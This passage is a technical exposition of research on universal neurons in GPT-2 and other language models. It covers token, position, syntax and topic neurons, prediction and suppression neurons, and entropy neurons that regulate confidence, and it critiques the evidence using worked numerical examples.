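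The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons do not specialise in a few tokens as those in the other OPT models do. Voita and colleagues attribute this to its layer normalisation, which it applies after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other models apply it before. If they are right, the unigram family depends on a design choice that is the same in every comparison between seeds. A family could then recur in all five GPT-2 runs and be missing from a model with a slightly different design.

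Voita and colleagues also found that token detectors share a property that was not used to select them. In over 80% of the detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that activate the neuron, so the neuron lowers those tokens' scores. A random direction would do this about half the time. For example, a neuron that detects "school" raises the scores of words such as "girl" and "district" and lowers the score of "school" itself. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing the current word from the residual stream to make room for a prediction of the next one. The shared property is better evidence for a real category than the response to a word alone, because an analyst who knows that a neuron is a token detector can predict that it probably lowers the scores of the tokens it detects. Gurnee and colleagues do not report the same test for unigram neurons in GPT-2.

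Alphabet neurons are a subclass of unigram neurons. Eighteen letters have at least one alphabet neuron above the cut-off, and some of these letters have several near-duplicates. The other eight may have neurons just below the cut-off, or none of their own. Alphabet neurons also respond, more weakly, to tokens that begin with their letter. A language model receives tokens as arbitrary numbers, without their spelling, so it can only have learned from the training text that "fish" and "from" both begin with "f".

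A yes/no label can miss this two-level response. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the lone letter "f", 1.5 on other tokens that begin with "f", and 0 elsewhere. The lone letter makes up 0.1% of tokens, and the others that begin with "f" make up 4%. The label "is the letter f" accounts for only 29% of the variance in activation, while "begins with f", which includes the lone letter, accounts for 84%. The higher-scoring label does not capture the neuron's response to the letter itself, which is four times as strong as its response to the other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues could see this difference by plotting the activations, but a program that chose only the highest-scoring label would not have found an alphabet family.

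Voita and colleagues' definition would probably exclude such a neuron too, because it counts weak and strong activations equally and far more than five tokens begin with "f". So which neurons belong to the unigram family depends on whether an analyst measures how strongly a neuron responds or only whether it responds.

### Previous-token, position, syntax and topic neurons

Gurnee and colleagues discovered previous-token neurons after noticing one neuron that seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma. They reran the unigram tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more, mostly in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0. A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, so these neurons rely on an attention layer to bring in information about the previous token. If an analyst ablates an attention head that carries the previous token, later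 layers may still get the same information through one of these neurons, which would make the head look less important than it is.

Position neurons activate according to how far into the text a token is, regardless of which token it is. Gurnee and colleagues found them in the first three layers, with a variety of activation patterns. Like unigram neurons, they seem redundant at first, because GPT-2 already adds a trained vector for each position at the start of the network.

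To find position neurons, Gurnee and colleagues followed the method of Voita and colleagues, which measures the mutual information between a neuron's state and the position. If $f_p$ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is on at position $p$, $f$ is the fraction over all positions, and $T$ is the length of the texts, then

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

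The result is zero if the neuron is equally likely to be on at every position, and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if it is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second. Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens and kept neurons that scored above 0.05. This cut-off excludes some neurons whose activity depends entirely on position. For example, a neuron that is always on at the first ten positions and off at all others scores only 0.03, even though neurons that switched on only at the first few positions prompted the search.

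Some position neurons in OPT form a more orderly group than any other family in this section. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off over alternating ranges of positions. Their patterns are nearly identical except for a shift, and together they cover every position, with none of the ten redundant. This order resembles that of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The larger OPT models have no such oscillating neurons. Their position neurons have broader patterns, such as being on only before a certain position. When Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model themselves, oscillating neurons appeared in the version trained for 300,000 batches but not in those trained for 50,000 or 150,000. A version without position vectors still developed position neurons, but not oscillating ones. Position neurons in general are therefore more robust than the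 oscillating subgroup.

Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms. Gurnee and colleagues found them throughout the network. The scores for these neurons are limited because spaCy can use the whole sentence to label a word, while GPT-2 can use only that word and the ones before it. In "they watch the match", a parser can use "the match" to confirm that "watch" is a verb, but GPT-2 has not reached those words yet. Even a neuron that perfectly tracked GPT-2's best estimate of the grammar would disagree with some of the labels.

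Separate evidence indicates that units that respond to grammar affect what models do. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in each of seven language models. Removing these units reduced accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for randomly chosen units. The average drop ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across models. The paper did not select units for recurrence across training seeds, so its results support the importance of syntax-responsive units in general more than that of the universal ones in GPT-2.

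Topic neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues call semantic neurons, respond to subjects, concepts or kinds of document. One is active in medical text such as research abstracts. Three others respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many are always active on text that isn't in English. These features are hard to test automatically because no simple property of a token identifies them. Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's record of each document's source and hand-named topics from a statistical topic model. They say this leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

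*Language Arithmetics* (2025) also found neurons in Llama-3.1 that are specific to each of 21 languages, mainly in the later layers. The study looked for neurons that distinguish one language from another, so these neurons may have a different function from GPT-2 neurons that are active on non-English text in general.

### Near-duplicates

Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to duplicate one another within a single model. Several unigram neurons often respond to the same word, and the researchers counted 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of each text. One neuron with larger output weights could apparently replace several.

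The correlations left out the beginning-of-sequence token, so any of the 105 neurons that passed the cut-off matched across seeds because of their activations on other tokens, not their shared response to the start of a text. Gurnee and colleagues do not explain why those other activations matched.

They offer five possible explanations for duplicates in general:

- **Weight decay.** Training penalises the sum of squared weights, which can make it cheaper to spread a computation over several neurons.
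- **Dropout.** If training randomly switches off neurons, a model benefits from having spares.
- **Leftovers.** Some duplicates may have been useful earlier in training and never disappeared.
- **Different rare features.** The duplicates may share a common feature but each respond to its own set of rarer ones.
- **Averaging.** Each neuron may detect the same feature with some independent error, so that the group is more accurate than any one neuron.

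The weight decay explanation works only if a neuron's output weights are large enough relative to its input weights. Suppose a neuron has input weights of length $u$ and output weights of length $w$, with a penalty of $u^2 + w^2$. Two copies with the same input weights and half the output weights each have the same combined effect and a total penalty of $2u^2 + w^2/2$. This is lower only if $w^2$ is more than twice $u^2$. Otherwise, the penalty on the second set of input weights is at least as large as the saving on the output weights.

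Dropout is an unlikely cause in these models. As Gurnee and colleagues note, GPT-2's training applied it to the output of the feed-forward layer and not to individual neurons, so no neuron had to compensate for another that had been switched off. The leftovers explanation also has a problem, because weight decay gradually shrinks weights that no longer improve predictions, but universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights.

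To choose between the explanations, Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron most similar to each neuron in the same model, comparing input weights and output weights separately. Very few neurons were literal copies. They take this as support for the last two explanations, because neurons that differ in rare features or errors should have similar but not identical weights. Universal neurons were much more similar to their closest matches than other neurons were to theirs, so duplication may be less common in the rest of the network.

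Weight similarity can't distinguish these two explanations, but averaging seems less likely for unigram neurons. If $k$ neurons have independent errors of equal variance, averaging them divides the variance by $k$, which is useful when the model's estimate is uncertain. But an early layer has almost exact information about the current token, so there should be little error to average away. Near-duplicates also respond differently to " on" and "On", which suggests that they handle different cases. An analyst could check this by subtracting the activations they share and looking at which tokens produce the remaining differences.

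### Families drawn from neurons that already recur

The main criticism of these families is that Gurnee and colleagues built them only from neurons they already knew to recur. The recurrence of unigram neurons is therefore no evidence that the unigram family is real. Many more neurons may respond to one word but have no close match in other runs. If so, knowing that a neuron is a unigram neuron would do little to help predict whether it recurs. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how many neurons below the cut-off would pass the same tests.

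The selection may also have made some families look more common than they are, which may partly explain why unigram neurons are the most common type among universal neurons. Correlation favours neurons with rare, large activations, such as those that respond to a single word. A topic neuron is less likely to be selected if its topic affects much of its layer, because that raises the rotation baseline.

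The choice of labels also biases which families are found. Tests based on the vocabulary are good at finding neurons that respond to vocabulary, as tests based on a grammar parser are for syntax neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found the previous-token family after they noticed one unusual neuron and shifted their labels by one token. They do not report trying a shift of two tokens. Other families may be missing because nobody wrote a suitable test.

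It is also hard to tell how much of the network the families cover, because Gurnee and colleagues do not give the number of neurons in each family or the share of universal neurons that fit none of them. They plot many examples in the appendix to the preprint, including 25 more previous-token neurons, 25 syntax neurons and 30 context neurons from the first medium model, and 20 position neurons from the first small model. They do not report applying the tests to the matching neurons in the other four models.

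The correlations provide some indirect evidence about those matching neurons. If a label removes 78% of a neuron's variance, and the neuron has a match in another model at a correlation of 0.82, the same label could remove as little as 21% of the match's variance. It would remove 86% if it accounted for everything the two neurons share. The same label probably fits most matches of clearly labelled neurons, but the match alone doesn't guarantee it.

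The variance scores answer part of the criticism. They test a label against all of a neuron's activations, including on tokens where the neuron should be inactive, and the labels were not chosen to agree between models. A neuron can recur without fitting any label, so a high score adds information beyond recurrence. Over millions of tokens, an unrelated label would remove almost none of the variance, so a high score is unlikely to be luck even with several hundred labels tried on each neuron. It shows that the label describes much of what the neuron responds to, but not that neurons with that kind of label form a natural group. Stricter tests of individual labels also check whether the neuron affects the model in the way the label implies.

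Voita and colleagues searched for token detectors among all the active neurons in the first half of each OPT model, without requiring that a neuron recur, and found them at every size except 350 million parameters. So selecting for universal neurons can't be the only reason that studies find neurons for single words. But each OPT size was trained only once, so these results can't show how much the number of detectors varies between seeds.

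The direct test would be to apply the labels to every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models and count the members of each family in each model. With 300 labels, this would take about 30 million scores per model, compared with the 9.7 billion correlations needed to match one pair of models.

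## Neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens

Unigram, syntax and topic neurons are grouped by the text that activates them. Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their effect on the model's output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, suppression neurons lower it, and partition neurons raise the probability of one part of the vocabulary and lower that of the rest. An analyst can look for all three using only a model's weights, which makes it practical to check every neuron in every training run, including neurons with no match in other runs.

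### The logit effect

If nothing else changes a neuron's contribution to the residual stream on the way to the output, the neuron changes the logits by

$$\frac{a_j}{s}\,\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$$

where $s$ is the spread by which the final layer normalisation divides the stream. Each entry of the logit effect, $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$, is the dot product of the neuron's output weights with one token's row of the unembedding matrix. Suppose the entry for "1970" is 0.4, the activation is 5 and $s$ is 2. The neuron then adds 1 to that token's logit. Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between entries matter.

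The logit effect covers only the direct path to the output. A neuron halfway through GPT-2 medium has about 12 layers above it, which can amplify its contribution, cancel it or use it for something else. Neurons in the last layer don't have this problem. The calculation also treats $s$ as fixed, although every neuron changes it slightly, and entropy neurons work mainly by changing it. The logit effect also doesn't measure when a neuron is active or how strongly. Its signs are usually right, because GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so a large activation in GPT-2 must be positive and raises the logits of tokens with positive entries.

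### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues applied the automated tests they had used on activations to the logit effects of universal neurons. A test for years, for example, measured how much of the variation in a neuron's effects across the vocabulary disappears when years are separated from all other tokens. In the first medium model, one neuron raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years, and leaves most other tokens almost unchanged. Another lowers the logits of the same numbers, and a third lowers those of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of all others, which makes the model more likely to start a new word than to continue the current one.

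These types differ in the shape of their logit effects, so an analyst can search for them without a list of labels. If $e_i$ is the effect on token $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary, and $V$ is the number of tokens, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i\left(\frac{e_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i\left(\frac{e_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

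If a neuron raises 100 tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary by 1 and has no effect on the rest, its mean effect is 0.002 and the standard deviation is about 0.045. The 100 tokens therefore lie more than 22 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging the cube of every token's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, gives a skew of about 22, and averaging the fourth power gives a kurtosis of about 500. If the neuron lowered the 100 tokens instead, the skew would be about -22 and the kurtosis would be the same.

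| Invented logit effect | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 100 tokens by 1 | 0.002 | +22.3 | 498 |
| Lowers 100 tokens by 1 | 0.002 | −22.3 | 498 |
| Raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

Prediction neurons therefore have high kurtosis and positive skew, suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, and partition neurons have high variance. Skew and kurtosis do not depend on the overall scale of the effects, so multiplying a neuron's effect on every token by ten leaves both unchanged.

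Real neurons also have small effects on tokens outside their main set, which can greatly reduce the kurtosis and skew. If the effects in the first row also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the kurtosis falls from 498 to about 17 and the skew from 22 to 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the kurtosis is only about 4, close to that of a bell curve, even though the 100 tokens are still five standard deviations above the others. Gurnee and colleagues use a kurtosis cutoff of 10 in some of their analysis, and this cutoff could exclude a neuron with a clear set of target tokens.

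Skew and kurtosis also don't measure whether the affected tokens are related in meaning. A neuron that raises the probability of 100 year tokens can have the same values as one that raises the probability of 100 unrelated tokens. Gurnee and colleagues define prediction and suppression neurons by their effect on a coherent set of tokens, but a count based only on skew and kurtosis also includes neurons whose effects are concentrated on a few unrelated tokens.

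There is stronger evidence that universal neurons form a real category. Gurnee and colleagues report that almost all universal neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. They selected universal neurons by activation, without using the output weights, so knowing that a late neuron recurs helps predict the shape of its effect on the logits.

### The " an" neuron

A neuron's weights show what it would do directly if it were active, but researchers have to intervene on its activation to find out whether it matters to a prediction. They did this for a neuron in the 32nd of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers while studying how the model chooses between " a" and " an". The choice depends on the word after the article, which the model has not yet produced.

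The researchers used a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", it favoured " a". They then ran the lemon prompt again but replaced part of the model's activity with its value from the apple prompt, a method called activation patching. Replacing the activation of neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Replacing the output of the whole feed-forward layer restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons had almost no net effect.

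The output weights fit this result. Their dot product with " an" is much larger than with randomly chosen tokens, and the other tokens that stand out include "an", " An" and "An". Over about 10 million tokens of the Pile, " an" was the model's top prediction more often at higher activations of this neuron, and always at the highest ones. But " an" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times, while the token occurred 12,000 times. Counting only top predictions therefore misses most of the places where the neuron could have helped by raising the probability of " an" from, say, 5% to 20%.

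A neuron that seemed to predict " though" also raised the probability of " however", and its activation tracked predictions of " though" much less closely. The one-token label was too narrow, as labels for a neuron's input can also be. The researchers then searched for neurons and tokens that were strongly linked to each other and only weakly to anything else. In each of the five best pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly related to the model's prediction of the token.

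The patching experiment shows that a single prediction neuron can have a large effect on which of two tokens the model favors. However, the experiment used only one pair of prompts. It also used only GPT-2 Large, which is a single training run, so it can't show whether other seeds produce an " an" neuron.

### The pattern across layers

To see where these families occur, Gurnee and colleagues calculated skew and kurtosis for every neuron in all five medium models, about 490,000 neurons. For this they replaced the dot products with cosine similarities, which removes the effect of differences in length between the tokens' unembedding vectors.

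The pattern was very similar in all five models. Prediction neurons become more common from around the middle of the network until almost the end, where suppression neurons suddenly become much more common. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2022 that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues use the pattern to revise that proposal, arguing that late layers both promote and suppress concepts.

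This is family-level recurrence, so the pattern could be the same even if the suppression neurons in each model lowered the probability of different tokens. The count includes every neuron, not just those already known to recur, so it avoids the main weakness of the families based on activating text.

Some of the pattern follows from the architecture. A neuron in the last layer can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, while earlier neurons can also pass information to later layers. So it's unsurprising that direct effects on the logits appear late. But this doesn't explain why the effects are concentrated on a few tokens, or why suppression neurons become dominant after prediction neurons do. The unembedding matrix alone can't explain the change with depth, since the calculation uses the same matrix for every layer.

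Another possible cause was that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A neuron that records for later layers that "1970" is present might write in the same direction as one that predicts "1970", and the logit effect could not distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate matrices, and found largely the same pattern. This extends the finding beyond GPT-2, but because the models differ in size, it adds no evidence about how much the pattern varies between seeds.

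### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to be active just before a year such as "1970", even though lowering the correct token's probability makes the prediction worse. The researchers suggest that the neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain.

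An example with invented numbers shows how this could improve predictions overall. Suppose years make up 0.2% of tokens, and a suppression neuron is active at 0.3% of positions, with a year following 40% of the time. The neuron is then active before 60% of all years but only about 0.18% of other tokens, so it is over 300 times as likely to be active before a year. Still, when it is active, the next token is usually not a year. If the earlier layers gave years a probability of 60% at these positions, lowering the logits of years by about 0.8 would correct the probability to 40%.

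An analyst who looked only at this neuron's activations might therefore conclude that it raises the probability of years, when its output weights lower it. Sorting neurons by input would group it with neurons that do raise that probability, while sorting by output would separate them.

### The ensemble hypothesis

The first medium model has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same sets of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for an ensemble hypothesis, in which combining several neurons gives the model a more robust and better calibrated estimate of whether, for example, a year comes next. If the estimates are calibrated, years follow about 40% of the time when the model gives them a 40% chance. The hypothesis applies the averaging explanation for near-duplicates to predictions.

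How much this helps depends on how independent the neurons' errors are. If each of $k$ neurons has error variance $v$ and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

With ten neurons and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, compared with 10% for independent errors, and adding more neurons can't bring it below 50%. Neurons in one layer all read the same residual stream, so a false signal in the stream that a year is coming may cause the same error in all of them.

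The neurons might also act in different contexts. One could affect the prediction of years in citations, another in dates of birth and a third in copyright notices. This would produce many neurons with similar logit effects too, and the examples in GPT-2 don't rule it out.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL 24 tokens of text and recorded the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons at the second-to-last token. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these activations whether the last token ended in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. This fits the observation that suppression neurons fire when the tokens they suppress are likely. Probes that combined several neurons were more accurate than single-neuron probes and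 sometimes more accurate than the model.

This result is compatible with the ensemble hypothesis, but it would also be expected if the neurons handled different contexts, because a classifier can combine their information as well as average out their errors. The probe also does not show that the model itself combines the neurons this way. The probe's advantage over the model is less impressive than it sounds, because Lad and colleagues trained the probe to answer one yes/no question, while the model has to choose among all tokens.

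A better test would be to ablate the year neurons one at a time and then in groups. If they form an ensemble, removing one should make predictions slightly worse wherever a year is plausible, and removing more should make them worse still. If each neuron handles a different kind of text, removing one should mainly affect predictions on that kind. An analyst could also compare the probability the model gives to years with how often years follow, before and after removing the suppression neurons. If those neurons improve calibration, the model should predict years too confidently without them.

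### Stages of inference and newer models

Lad and colleagues used the depth pattern as part of a broader account of how language models process text. Wes Gurnee was an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication. They studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four overlapping stages:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
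2. Middle layers build up features of the text's meaning.
3. Later layers turn these features into predictions, and prediction neurons become common.
4. The last layers refine the predictions, and suppression neurons take over.

To track when predictions form, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. They then measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the model's final ones. The gap starts to close around the middle of the network, and it closes fastest where prediction neurons are becoming more common. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network and become less common over the last 10%.

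The families vary greatly in size between models. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of a layer's neurons can be prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. Lad and colleagues did not isolate the reasons for these differences. An analyst could use the pattern to predict where these neurons will be in a new model, but not how many it will have.

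Lad and colleagues call the last stage "residual sharpening" because they think suppression neurons remove unlikely options and make the model more confident. To test this, they ran a block of five layers with each layer repeated once. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the predictions, meaning that probability was concentrated on fewer tokens. But the repeated layers also contained attention heads, prediction neurons and other components, so the effect might not come from suppression neurons.

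A suppression neuron can make a model more or less confident, depending on how probable the suppressed tokens were. Suppose it lowers the logits of years by 1. If years had a probability of 20%, this falls to about 8%, and the model becomes more certain that something else comes next. A probability of 80% would fall to about 60%, making the model less certain. Gurnee and colleagues allowed for both possibilities when they wrote that suppression neurons sharpen predictions or make them better calibrated. Removing only the suppression neurons from the last layers and measuring the entropy would show which effect is more common.

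There is a further difficulty with the Llama and Qwen results. These models use SwiGLU layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}^j\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

SiLU is shaped like GELU, but the second term can easily be negative, in which case the neuron lowers the probability of tokens that its logit effect seems to raise. Reversing the signs of both $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$ leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged but reverses the skew, turning a "prediction" neuron into a "suppression" neuron. Standard random initialisation and training methods favour neither sign, so the two types should be about equally common in each layer. Lad and colleagues report that suppression neurons overtake prediction neurons in all 16 models, five of which use SwiGLU.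 Supporting that claim for those five requires checking the sign of each neuron's activations as well as its weights. The increase in kurtosis with depth is unaffected, because kurtosis is the same for either sign.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also reports that prediction and suppression neurons, taken together, tend to appear in the last layers. It examined six such neurons in OLMo-7B, one from each of six classes based on both input and output weights, and all six were in the last layers.

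*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in models that run the same block of layers several times. Most of these models have them mainly in the final group of layers, which runs once, after the repeated block. Ouro is an exception and has them in the repeated block. Because the weights are the same on every pass, the logit effect of a neuron in that block can't change between passes, even if its activation does. An analyst would have to measure their activations to find out whether Ouro uses these neurons on every pass or mainly on the last one, just before the output.

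## Neurons that change the model's confidence or switch off attention heads

A neuron's logit effect describes its influence on the output well only if the size of the residual stream stays about the same. Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing that size. They can raise or lower the model's confidence in a prediction, but they have almost no logit effect, so a search for prediction, suppression or partition neurons misses them. Other neurons control how much an attention head adds to the stream.

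### A large neuron that seemed to do nothing

Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in the first medium GPT-2 model. They expected these neurons to be important because weight decay penalizes large weights. Most were uninteresting and responded mainly to the beginning-of-sequence token. The exception was L23.945, neuron 945 in the last layer (layers are numbered from 0). Its weights were the 15th largest in the model, yet its logit effect varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron.

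A neuron in the last layer can affect only the final logits, so it was unclear why training had kept such large weights in a neuron that barely changed them. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it works through the final layer normalisation. Suppose the neuron writes in a direction that the unembedding matrix barely reads, at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, $\mathbf{r}$. Its contribution makes the stream longer. Layer normalisation then brings the stream back to its standard size, which shrinks $\mathbf{r}$ by a factor of

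$$\frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + a_j^2\,\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j\|^2}}$$

compared with its size if the neuron were silent. Since the logits depend almost entirely on $\mathbf{r}$, they all shrink by this factor.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 51%, 31% and 19%. The tokens stay in the same order of probability, but the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. Raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by one number during text generation, has the same effect.

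The formula also shows why the neuron needs large weights. To halve the logits, its contribution must be about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the stream. A contribution a fifth as long as the rest shrinks the logits by only 2%.

### Forcing the neuron on

To test this explanation, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the activation of L23.945 greatly increased both the number by which layer normalisation divides the stream and the entropy of the predictions, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident.

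None of the 20 random neurons was in the top tenth by weight size or the bottom tenth by variance of logit effect. The experiment therefore shows that L23.945 differs from ordinary neurons, but not whether its large weights or its low-variance logit effect is responsible. A neuron with equally large weights but an ordinary logit effect would be a more informative comparison, because it would also increase the norm of the residual stream.

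Gurnee and colleagues call L23.945 an entropy neuron. They also found a neuron in the previous layer, L22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising L22.2882's activation reduced the divisor and lowered the average entropy, so they call it an anti-entropy neuron.

An anti-entropy neuron can work only if the stream already extends in the entropy neuron's direction. Let $p$ be the length of the part of the stream that the unembedding reads, $c$ the amount already present along the entropy neuron's direction, and $d$ the amount that a neuron adds along it. The total length is

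$$\sqrt{p^2 + (c+d)^2}$$

With $p = 10$ and $c = 6$, the stream's length is about 11.7 before the neuron adds anything. An anti-entropy neuron that adds −6 reduces the length to 10, and the logits grow by 17%. If $c$ were zero, adding a value of either sign would lengthen the stream and raise the entropy. The results therefore fit Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the model maintains one or more directions for its overall uncertainty, which different neurons can raise or lower.

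In some cases, however, raising the activation of L23.945 lowered the entropy, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. Shrinking every logit by the same factor can never lower the entropy, so something else must have happened. The neuron may have shortened the stream because $c$ was negative. Another possible cause is the trained shift that GPT-2 adds after dividing the stream. This shift contributes a fixed set of logits that do not shrink, so lengthening the stream moves the prediction towards a fixed distribution rather than towards equal probabilities. If that distribution is more concentrated than the current prediction, the entropy falls.

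Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment in the first small model and found a pair of opposed neurons with even stronger effects. In both models they set the activations by hand, so the results show what the neurons can do, but not whether they do it on ordinary text.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the neurons' effects on ordinary text. (Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda are authors of both papers.) They picked six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had large output weights and unusually uniform logit effects. They ablated each one by fixing its activation at its average, first letting the normalisation divisor change and then holding it at its original value. If $T$ is the average absolute change in loss in the first case and $D$ is the change in the second, the share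 of the effect that passes through normalisation is

$$1 - \frac{D}{T}$$

For example, if ablation changes the loss by 0.03 on average ($T$), but by 0.006 with the divisor held fixed ($D$), the share of the effect that goes through the divisor is 80%. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, $T$ and $D$ did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, $D$ was much smaller than $T$, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

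Training left GPT-2 Small with about a dozen directions in which a neuron can write with almost no influence on the logits. This is surprising because the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so every direction could have a substantial effect. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. The unembedding's singular values dropped sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th of the 768 directions. They call the directions after this drop an effective null space, and all six entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions.

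They then calculated, for every neuron in the last layer, the fraction of its output weights that lies in the null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\mathbf{V}_0^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}$$

Here the columns of $\mathbf{V}_0$ are the 12 directions with the smallest singular values. A random direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125. The neurons with the largest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect passing through normalisation.

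Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. A neuron that writes in directions the unembedding maps to almost zero must have a $D$ close to zero, so its share will be close to 100% if it has any effect at all. Choosing neurons with large weights and tiny logit effects amounts to choosing neurons that write in these directions. The definitions don't guarantee that the null space has such a clear edge, or that removing the neurons that write there changes the loss. In Meta's LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons whose ablation noticeably changed the entropy but rarely changed the most likely token.

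Entropy neurons were present in all seven models examined, which were GPT-2 Small and Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2's normalisation doesn't subtract the average, but it still divides by the size of the stream, and the mechanism requires only that division. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

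Dropout may explain part of this difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, and the gap was largest for about the last ten directions. In the larger models, they treated the lowest 1% of directions as the null space, but those directions may influence the logits more in some models than in others. The standard Pythia models were trained without dropout, so their entropy neurons could have a larger direct effect. But the comparison measured only the singular values, so it doesn't show that dropout produces more or stronger entropy neurons.

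### Hedging and repeated text

Entropy neurons can reduce a model's loss when it confidently predicts the wrong token. Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, by capping its activation at its average. The loss fell slightly where the model had predicted the correct token, but rose where it had confidently predicted a wrong one. In one text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

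Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.01 if that token comes next and 4.6 if the other one does. Halving the logits lowers the 99% to about 91%, and the losses become 0.10 and 2.4. This lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 3.7% of the time in such cases.

Models are often very confident when text repeats itself. Attention heads called induction heads detect the repeat and raise the probability of the token that came next the first time, such as "Smith" after "Mr." Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages and repeated each one immediately. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell substantially, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they capped neuron 11.2378 at its average from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so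 the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence in the repeat. In 1,000 natural texts that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, capping it lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

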